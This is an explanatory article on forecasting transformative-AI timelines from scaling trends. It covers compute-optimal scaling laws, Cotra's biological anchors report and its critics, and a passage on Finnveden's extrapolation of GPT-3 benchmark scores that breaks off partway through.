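# Forecasting AI timelines from scaling trends: compute anchors and benchmark thresholds

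## How a scaling trend becomes a date

AI timeline forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or influence. That level is usually transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy or on science is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers can't directly measure how far away such a system is, but they can measure how much computation goes into training an AI model and how regularly models improve as that amount grows. Forecasters extend one of these trends, choose a point on it that will count as arrival, and read off the year. Understanding this method requires a few terms from machine learning and two empirical laws, published in 2020 and 2022, that differ on how best to allocate a fixed amount of computation.

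### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training runs the model over text and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

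A model's loss is its average error at this task, measured as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent. Loss has a minimum above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "tomorrow is Monday" and "tomorrow is Tuesday" are both possible sentences (Nardo, 2022, *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*). The part of the loss above this minimum is called the reducible loss.

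Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short rule approximates it:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Together they make 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run of D tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller parts of the calculation, chiefly the part that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the rule gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

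A fixed compute budget therefore fixes the product of N and D. In Nardo's example, a developer can use the same compute to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 5 percent of the available text or a model of 10 billion parameters on 50 percent of it. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, for predicting which model will have the lower loss. The split between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss for the budget is called compute-optimal.

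### Two laws for spending a budget

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell smoothly as a power law: each doubling of N, with enough data, cut it by about 5 percent. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The best use of a growing budget was therefore to put most of it into size and to stop training well before the model had learned all it could from the data. In their fit the optimal N grows as C^0.73 and the optimal D as C^0.27. (The exponents must add up to one, because N times D is proportional to C.)

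Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using more than 400 training runs of models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponents in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size of model within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses. These methods gave exponents for N of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively, which implies that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as C^0.5.

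According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's law implies that ten times the compute should go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Their own law implies increasing both by about 3.2 times. The difference grows over the larger increases in compute that interest forecasters. With a million times the compute, Kaplan's exponents give about 24,000 times the parameters and 42 times the tokens, while Hoffmann's give a thousand times as many of both.

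Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its runs, so the loss partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. This made short training on little data look worse than it was. Many of the earlier models were also very small. In 2024, Pearce and Song and Porian and colleagues also attributed part of the disagreement to differences in how the two teams had counted parameters and compute and tuned their training. All of these explanations point to flaws in the earlier estimate, and the field has largely followed Hoffmann.

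### The loss formula and its constants

The formula from Hoffmann's third method matters most for forecasting, because it gives a loss for any combination of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The second term adds the loss due to having only N parameters, and the last adds the loss due to training on only D tokens. With the published constants, the formula is L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

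The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens follows from the loss formula. At a fixed budget, 1 percent more parameters means 1 percent fewer tokens. This swap lowers the parameter term by α percent and raises the data term by β percent, so loss is lowest when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. Combined with C = 6ND, this condition implies that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are equal, both exponents are one half.

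The constants turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, refitted the same formula to 240 of Hoffmann's runs, recovered from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
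| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Exponent of N | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Optimal tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Hoffmann's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper also printed β rounded to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The paper's own results showed a sign of the error, since its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods implied about 20, as did the Chinchilla model that the team trained to test its law.

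That model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula shows where the ratio of 70 tokens per parameter came from. The original constants give a parameter term of 0.085 and a data term of 0.142, which implies that the model had too little training text for its size. Epoch's constants give 0.082 and 0.075, which is close to balance. The two sets of constants give more similar results for the return on compute. Along the optimal path, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30 percent with the original constants and by 34 percent with Epoch's, which is why forecasters count compute in factors of ten.

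Later work mostly supports equal scaling but leaves more doubt about the ratio of 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. It drifted with compute only when errors in the counts affected small and large models unequally. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of the transformer set both exponents, α and β, to one third, and that data and design change only the coefficients. They find that N grows as C^0.5 in both Hoffmann's runs and Farseer, an independent collection of training runs.

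*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) disputes the formula itself, which has separate terms for model size and data. It shows that the formula predicts poorly where size is large and data small, or the reverse. Its own version raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. On the Farseer data, the best ratio of tokens to parameters then falls slowly as compute grows, though on the paper's own runs it would rise. The Farseer result amounts to N growing as about C^0.55 to C^0.58, still much nearer to Hoffmann's exponent than to Kaplan's. The ratio itself is less certain. One order of magnitude beyond the Farseer data, the old and new formulas prescribe ratios that differ about tenfold, and for a model of given size, a tenfold error in tokens means a tenfold error in compute.

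Even if the compute-optimal ratio of model size to training data is right, it only minimises loss for a given training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. As Besiroglu and colleagues note, developers who must serve many users usually do better with a smaller model trained for longer. A forecast built on compute-optimal training therefore assumes the least training compute needed to reach a given loss, but companies may train their models differently.

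### Requirement, supply and waiting time

Scaling laws contain no dates. To get one, a forecaster needs a requirement R, the compute that transformative AI would take to train, and a supply S, the compute that the largest training run can command today. If the supply grows by a factor g every year, it reaches S·g^t after t years. Setting that equal to R gives the waiting time:

t = log(R/S) / log(g)

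Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" has this structure, as Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has it too. The model estimates the compute required (R) and projects algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of compute, which together make up g. Both the report and the model put a probability distribution on R, so each produces a distribution of dates.

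Algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, can enter the formula on either side but should be counted only once. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, forecasters can either divide R by three or count each available operation as three. They usually do the latter and call the result effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

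If the requirement is a million times the present supply of effective compute, and that supply grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the wait is log(1,000,000)/log(2.4) = 6/0.38, or about 16 years. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Epoch AI's data, gives a factor of 10.7 a year, which combines 3.6-fold growth in compute with 3.0-fold growth in efficiency. At that rate the wait is about 6 years.

In this example, a tenfold error in R, which the uncertain ratio of tokens to parameters could produce, moves the date by 2.6 years at the slower growth rate and by about one year at the faster. Mistaking one rate for the other moves it by ten years. Critics have tended to focus on R, which looks like the most speculative part of these forecasts, but g can matter more when the gap is this wide. Holding g constant is also a simplification. Spending on training cannot outgrow the economy forever, so a forecast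 that runs for decades has to let the rate fall.

### Two kinds of anchor

Forecasters can estimate the growth rate from past data, but not the requirement, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system. They instead base their estimate of the requirement on something familiar, which they call an anchor.

A compute anchor is a direct estimate of the training compute that transformative AI needs, here based on the human brain. The forecaster estimates how many parameters (N) a model would need to match the brain, uses a scaling law to find how many tokens (D) to train it on, and calculates the training compute as 6ND. The calculation doesn't use test performance. The forecast date is the first year in which someone can afford the training run, assuming that a model of that size, properly trained, would be capable enough.

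A benchmark anchor is a level of measured performance, such as the score of human experts on a test, that the forecaster treats as the point of arrival. The forecaster fits a curve to the results of existing models and extends it to that level. If the curve plots performance against compute, the compute at which it crosses the threshold is R, and the waiting-time formula converts R into a date. The forecast rests mainly on the assumption that a system with that score would transform the economy or science. It requires no estimate of the size of the brain.

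A forecaster makes three decisions in turning a scaling trend into a date, though people arguing about timelines often treat the choice of anchor as the whole method. One decision is what to extrapolate. It can be an input, such as the compute that companies can buy, or a result, such as loss, a test score or the length of task a model can finish.

Forecasters can plot test scores against compute or against the calendar. To get a date from the compute curve, they also need a forecast of how much compute will be available. The calendar curve gives a date directly, but its slope includes the effects of rising spending, falling chip prices and better algorithms over the years it covers. If companies stopped raising their budgets, the calendar trend would slow, even if scores kept rising with compute as before.

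The last decision is what counts as arrival, and the trend does not determine it. Two forecasters may agree on every data point and growth rate, yet one may accept a score that the other thinks is far too easy. If the stricter threshold takes ten thousand times more effective compute, their dates differ by more than ten years when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and by about four years when it grows by a factor of 10.7.

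## Waiting for a brain-sized model

The best-known compute anchor comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) asked when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. She defined this as a single model that, with many copies running, would raise economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

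Her draft is more than 200 pages long, but its main calculation follows the compute-anchor method outlined earlier. She starts with how much computation a human brain performs each second, uses it to estimate how much computation an AI model would need to run, and derives the number of parameters from that estimate.

### From the brain to a running model

A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations (FLOP), so Cotra had to estimate how many a computer would need to perform each second to match one. Her main source was a 2020 report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at 10^14 to 10^15 and estimated that each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Cotra allowed for uncertainty about how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce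 one signal and arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^15 and a long tail of higher values.

Cotra raised the median for the model itself tenfold, to 10^16. Some adjustment was necessary because the brain's figure never changes, while AI methods improve. Without one, a forecaster in 1980 would have reached the same requirement for that year's much cruder algorithms. To choose the size of the adjustment, she drew on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's finding that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. She also compared AI models with animals: AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as sophisticated as a bee. On the other hand, a transformative model could need less computation because it could do without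 many abilities that our ancestors needed to survive. The factor of ten is her judgement of how these considerations balance, and she widened the range around it to reflect her doubts.

The comparison with bees is hard to evaluate. In *Biological Anchors*, his Astral Codex Ten review of the report, Scott Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at, since one wins video games and the other stings people.

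Cotra measures the compute needed to run a model in FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A language model processes about three or four words in a subjective second. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person may need a thousand times the hardware, but the compute it uses per subjective second stays the same.

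Hardware fast enough to run such a model already existed. Alexander pointed out that a Japanese supercomputer could perform 10^17 FLOP/s, ten times the requirement. According to Cotra, the obstacle was the cost of training.

### From a running model to a training run

In ordinary neural networks, computation per prediction rises in step with the number of parameters, typically at 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second, a range that covers the firing rate of synapses, the speed of speech and reading, and human reaction times. Together these figures give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which implies about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly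 fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and more than a thousand times GPT-3's parameter count.

The next step is to estimate the number of data points, which Cotra assumed would grow as a power of the number of parameters. Learning theory suggests an exponent of 1, meaning that a model twice the size needs twice the data. The experiments available in 2020 gave conflicting exponents. Kaplan's work gave 0.37, which follows from his rule for spending a compute budget (0.27 divided by 0.73), and 0.74, from a different measure of how much data a model needs. The 2017 paper *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* gave 1.39 across several kinds of task. Cotra chose a median of 0.8 with wide uncertainty, two years before Hoffmann's law put the exponent close to 1.

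The calculation so far assumes that every data point takes the same amount of compute. A language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts the next token, but a model learning to run a company might have to act for months before anyone could tell whether a small change to its parameters had made it better or worse. Cotra uses the term "effective horizon length" for the amount of experience needed to judge such a change, measured in subjective seconds. The compute needed per data point grows in proportion to this length, because the model has to run for the whole horizon to produce one useful signal.

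Her formula for the training compute is

C = F × H × K·N^0.8

where F is the running cost in FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length, and K·N^0.8 is the number of data points. In one of her examples, K is 1,700.

Suppose the horizon is one subjective year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds. This is the middle of the range that Cotra regarded as a cautious default. With N = 3 × 10^14, the term N^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or about two per parameter. At one subjective year each, they require about 2 × 10^22 subjective seconds of experience. Each second takes 10^16 FLOP, so the training run takes about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. At Cotra's estimate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, the run would cost about 2 × 10^21 dollars.

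Her own median for this case is 10^38 FLOP. She multiplied whole probability distributions together, so her medians needn't match the product of the central values. The gap is larger for shorter horizons. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the same arithmetic gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, while her median is 10^31.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra had no single best guess for the horizon, so she divided the possibilities into short, medium and long ranges, each spanning a factor of a thousand. She added three anchors based on other measures of biological computation or information. All the requirements assume 2020 algorithms.

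| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
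| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP, then added a factor of about a thousand because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The genome anchor keeps the brain's FLOP/s and the long horizon but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each computing at the 10^4 FLOP/s of a nematode worm, for 10^16 seconds.

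Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor's estimate is roughly the minimum compute needed. She started with the highest estimates, judging it 90 percent likely that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, and 80 percent likely that the long-horizon network's compute or less would be. She set the remaining weights by how plausible she found each way of needing less compute. She doubted that anyone could soon design a network as compact as the genome, since it would need over a million times fewer parameters than an ordinary network that takes the same compute to run. She still gave the genome anchor 10 percent because the genome's size might indicate how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons.

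Some of the original distributions also implied a fair chance that the training runs of 2019 were already large enough to produce a transformative model. Cotra ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP that trained AlphaStar and discounted amounts up to 10^27, arguing that some company would already have paid for a transformative model at those prices. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It removed about 10 percent of the short-horizon distribution and had little effect on the other distributions.

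### When a developer could pay

In Cotra's model, three trends close the gap between the requirement and the budget, and each eventually reaches a limit. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling about a millionfold. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, a ceiling she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She expected algorithmic progress to halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a total reduction of between ten and 100,000 times, depending on the anchor. This is slower than the 16-month halving time measured in image recognition, because researchers had worked directly on reducing the computation needed for image recognition and nobody could yet do the same for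 a transformative model.

While all three trends continue, they multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, which is close to the slower of the two rates in the earlier waiting-time example. In 2025 the supply is a billion dollars at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The short-horizon median of 10^31 is then about 11 years away, in 2036. The larger requirements take longer than the simple formula implies, because spending reaches its ceiling of roughly $400 billion in the early 2040s and can afterwards grow only as fast as the economy. Effective compute then grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The medium-horizon median arrives in about 2047 and the long-horizon median in about 2060. (These dates count algorithmic progress only from 2025.)

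Cotra combined all the anchors and found a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. According to Epoch AI's visual summary of the report, her model gives a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra thought reasonable inputs could move the median to as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. She later moved her own forecast to an earlier date, and Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026 that effective compute had grown faster than she expected.

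Strictly, these are the probabilities that a developer can afford the training run. The developer would also need suitable data and training environments, and would have to solve any problems that appeared at that scale. But researchers might find a cheaper route, or build a system that transforms the economy while remaining worse than people at many things. Cotra thought these considerations roughly cancelled out around the median. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the near future, when there is little time to overcome obstacles, and too low for later years, when researchers have had decades to find alternatives.

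*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* attributes the flattening of the curve late in the century mainly to the assumed ceilings, under which algorithms stop improving after about 45 years and prices stop falling after about 50. The evolution anchor reaches a probability of 50 percent in about 2090 and then stays there, because only economic growth still adds to the supply.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, set the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra. Their forecasts therefore also depend on the premises behind her requirement. Both also model how AI could speed up its own development by automating research.

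### Whether the brain constrains a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) He argued that brains and computers use computation in different ways, so the amount one uses is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs. As an analogy, he noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be absurd to forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the computation a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence, and measuring the brain can't reveal that.

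Before Cotra, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had forecast AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. The standard objection, which Carlsmith repeated in Coefficient Giving's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, is that a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and offered further arguments to address it. Cotra includes the computation needed to produce the software, since a neural network acquires its abilities through training. This improves on comparing hardware alone, but it assumes that training a large enough network for long enough would produce the right software.

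The two sides also drew different lessons from the method's history. In *Bio Anchors*, Alexander's retelling of the dispute, Open Philanthropy argues that the same calculation would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years, and that a stable forecast is at least better than one that moves later every year. Yudkowsky replies that people keep making estimates of this kind and that none has ever worked. He expects that two years before AGI arrives, someone will publish another estimate that puts it 30 years away. He gives no date himself because he thinks nobody can predict when AGI will arrive until it is very close, and perhaps not even then.

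Whether the comparison with power is fair depends on how well computation predicts ability. Power is a poor guide, since two computers with the same supply can differ enormously in what they do. Computation should be a better one if neural networks and animal brains of similar size turn out to have similar abilities. In 2020 Cotra's framework implied that the best models should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw nothing in their performance that clearly contradicted this. Holden Karnofsky describes one direct test of the bee comparison in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, looked for the most impressive things that honeybees can do and concluded that AI systems could apparently do them too. But a match with bees is weak evidence that similar size will mean similar ability at the human level.

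On Cotra's figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution. If evolutionary computation predicted ability, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons. Cotra used this example to argue that the evolution anchor is probably too high. It supports that conclusion, and also Yudkowsky's more general point that evolution can use many orders of magnitude more computation to produce an ability than engineers need.

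Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra doesn't make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the common objections to the method. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread gradually, bringing in money, data and talent, until some combination can automate enough of science. He also accepts that computation is probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could make the large training runs unnecessary. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences on AI that are almost certain to matter.

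Karnofsky still used Cotra's projections to limit how early or late a reasonable forecast could be. On those projections, developers could afford almost any training run they might plausibly need by 2060, and they would have had 40 years to deal with the other obstacles. He therefore put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50 percent and said he would struggle to understand anyone who put it below 25 or above 75 percent. He put it at two in three by 2100, when developers might be able to afford even a rerun of evolution. He gave at least 10 percent for 2036 and found it hard to sympathise with estimates above 50 percent, because the long-horizon training runs would still be too expensive and 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data.

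The reply works better for the late bound than for the early one. The late bound only requires that a huge, crude training run would probably succeed. If the brain is an inefficient guide and another method needs less computation, that would only bring the date forward. The early bound requires that transformative AI can't be built with much less computation than the anchors suggest, which Yudkowsky disputes. If he is right, the method gives no strong reason to put a low probability on the next few years. Even the late bound is uncertain. Cotra left a 10 percent chance that none of her anchors would be sufficient, and assumed that in that case nobody would develop transformative AI this century.

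### Whether a model must see more than a person

A person reaches full productivity after about a billion seconds of experience. The brain-sized model in the worked example needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points. Even if each data point takes one second, that is 650,000 times as much experience as a person needs. This difference accounts for most of the gap between the lifetime anchor and the neural-network anchors.

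The argument for the lifetime anchor is that humans already learn this efficiently. A human brain learns everything it knows with about 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. On this view, the estimates for neural networks are enormous because current methods waste compute, and better methods could eliminate most of that waste. Karnofsky knew AI researchers who thought that Cotra had underrated her more aggressive anchors and that the giant training runs were unnecessary.

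Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 5 percent, mainly because the leading models of the time needed far more experience than a person does, yet none was close to being transformative. A person would need about 3,000 years, or 100 lifetimes, to read GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI Five had played Dota 2 for 7,000, while professional human players train for a few years. Cotra also noted that learning over a lifetime is more like manufacturing a product than operating one, and Christiano's comparisons suggested that human technology falls further behind nature in manufacturing, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

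Evolution may also have given babies expectations about faces, objects and language that a neural network has to learn from scratch. If so, the computation needed to produce a person's abilities includes some of the computation that evolution performed. A defender of the lifetime anchor can answer that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so it has little room for ready-made knowledge. But the genome might contain a compact and very good learning method that took hundreds of millions of generations to evolve. Engineers who lacked that method would have to search for it themselves, which could take a lot of computation, or make up for it with more data.

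Cotra's other argument is economic. In 2020 the lifetime anchor implied a good chance that $30 million to $1 billion would buy enough computation to train a transformative model. Several companies could afford to train one, but none had. The anchor also implied that AI's contribution to the economy could jump very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, with no intermediate stage. She thought investors would have noticed if this were about to happen.

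The economic argument is good evidence against the lowest compute requirements, but Cotra did not think it counted against requirements above 10^27 FLOP, and the anchor's median is 10^28. The argument from data therefore matters more for most of the distribution. It fits Cotra's question of how much computation a project would need with 2020 algorithms and a few years of further work. It is less decisive about later decades. Her model includes better learning methods only as part of a steady halving of the compute requirement, so it leaves little room for a sudden improvement in how much a model learns from each example.

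She described two ways the lifetime anchor could still prove right. A model might need only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, at most a thousandth of her estimate for the brain, and learn from feedback that arrives within 10 seconds. Or a brain-sized model might learn from far less data than the trend predicts. On her supply figures, a developer could afford the anchor's median requirement in about 2029, so the lifetime anchor is one of the few parts of the forecast that can be tested early.

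### Whether a long horizon is necessary

Horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the training compute by a million and, with her medians and growth rates, moves the date from about 2036 to about 2060. According to Karnofsky, the report's technical reviewers considered this part the most contentious.

Cotra expected models with short horizons to do a lot of useful work, such as answering customer calls, completing code and arranging meetings. She doubted that they could transform the economy, because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as quickly as a person. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, is much slower than that and had not improved dramatically in decades. She concluded that a model would probably have to learn how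 to learn, which is called meta-learning. To tell which of two models learns better, the trainer has to let both learn something, which may take hours or months. Evolution faced the same problem, because an animal's ability to learn affected its reproduction over a generation, which lasted months or years.

Cotra argued that meta-learning's limited results by 2020 didn't show that the idea doesn't work. She estimated the compute needed to train a model that could pick up a new video game as fast as a person, assuming 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. Her formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million for something with little commercial value, so it was unsurprising that nobody had tried it. Under the genome anchor, however, the same experiment would have cost less than $3 million. The lack of a successful demonstration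 at that price was one of her reasons for doubting the genome anchor.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* returned to Cotra's idea to explain a difference between people and AI systems. People usually do better on a hard task if they have more time, but an AI system's results stop improving when the task is beyond its horizon. This suggests that long tasks pose a special difficulty for these systems. It doesn't show that training on long tasks is the only remedy, and the compute needed to train a long-horizon model depends on whether it is.

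Developers can avoid training on long tasks from start to finish in several ways. A model can imitate experts whose actions reflect long experience, or a person can reward each step that looks likely to pay off later, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning, string many of them together to reach a better answer, and then train the model to produce that answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, works on a similar principle. Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI Five became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasted about 20, because its excellent short-term tactics made up for its mediocre strategy.

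Long tasks also take less time than Cotra's longest horizons suggest. If a scientist working 40 hours a week needs a year to produce one useful result, the horizon is about 2,000 hours, or 7 million seconds. That is near the bottom of a range that extends to a billion seconds.

Most practical tasks involve a mixture of short and long skills, so the horizon in the formula is an average. That average depends heavily on how quickly the need for long examples declines. Cotra considered a series of horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. If 80 percent of the training data can have the shortest horizon, 80 percent of the remainder the next shortest, and so on, the average is about 15 minutes. If the proportion at each step is 20 percent, the average is 4.4 years. No experiment in 2020 could show which figure was closer to the truth.

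Cotra was at first inclined to think that the long examples would use most of the training compute, since one-year examples making up only 1 percent of the data would raise the average horizon to more than three days. By the end she was unsure, because other researchers had persuaded her that learning to predict what comes next might take nearly all the compute, after which a model could learn long tasks from relatively few examples. On that view, the short-horizon anchor is roughly right even if the finished system works on projects that last for months. She put the most weight on medium horizons because she expected the shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Karnofsky thought she had still been too conservative.

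## Extrapolating test scores to human level

Unlike Cotra's calculation, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses test results. He took the published scores of GPT-3 and seven smaller models on a range of language tests and extended the trend to estimate how much compute it would take to get close to the best possible scores. He wanted evidence about when transformative AI would arrive, although he doubted that a model with near-perfect scores on these tests would be transformative.

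### Reading compute off a curve of scores

The tests fell into eleven categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and choosing the right ending for a passage. OpenAI had run them "few-shot", meaning that each prompt contained a few solved examples and the model answered a new question without further training. Finnveden found high few-shot scores more impressive than high scores from a model trained for one test, because that training can teach the model statistical quirks in the test's questions.

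Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, since guessing earns 50 percent on a yes-or-no test and almost nothing on arithmetic. Finnveden therefore rescaled them:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Where he knew the human score, he set the maximum about 5 points above it. Suppose guessing earns 25 percent on a test and people score 90 percent, so the maximum is 95 percent. A model that scores 60 percent then has a normalised score of 50 percent, and human level is 93 percent. He averaged the eleven categories with equal weight. Averaging the individual tests would have given too much weight to arithmetic, which had ten tests, while a typical category had four or five. The largest models had also suddenly improved at arithmetic.

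OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. By Kaplan's law, this was far more than the small models needed, so they scored unusually well for their size, and a curve of scores against size would have been too flat. Finnveden therefore plotted the scores against loss. This assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the tests, whether they reached it through size or data.

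He then fitted two kinds of curve to the points, a straight line and an S-curve, or sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here p is the normalised score, x₀ is the value of x at which p reaches 50 percent, and k is the steepness. x can be the logarithm of loss (with its sign reversed) or of compute, because loss falls roughly as a power of compute, so the two logarithms are linearly related. An S-curve is hard to fit before the data have passed its midpoint. Finnveden expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90 percent and guessed that the S-curves were slightly pessimistic. When a commenter on a later version objected that S-curves extrapolate badly, Finnveden granted that how quickly scores rise above chance might be weak evidence of how quickly they approach the maximum.

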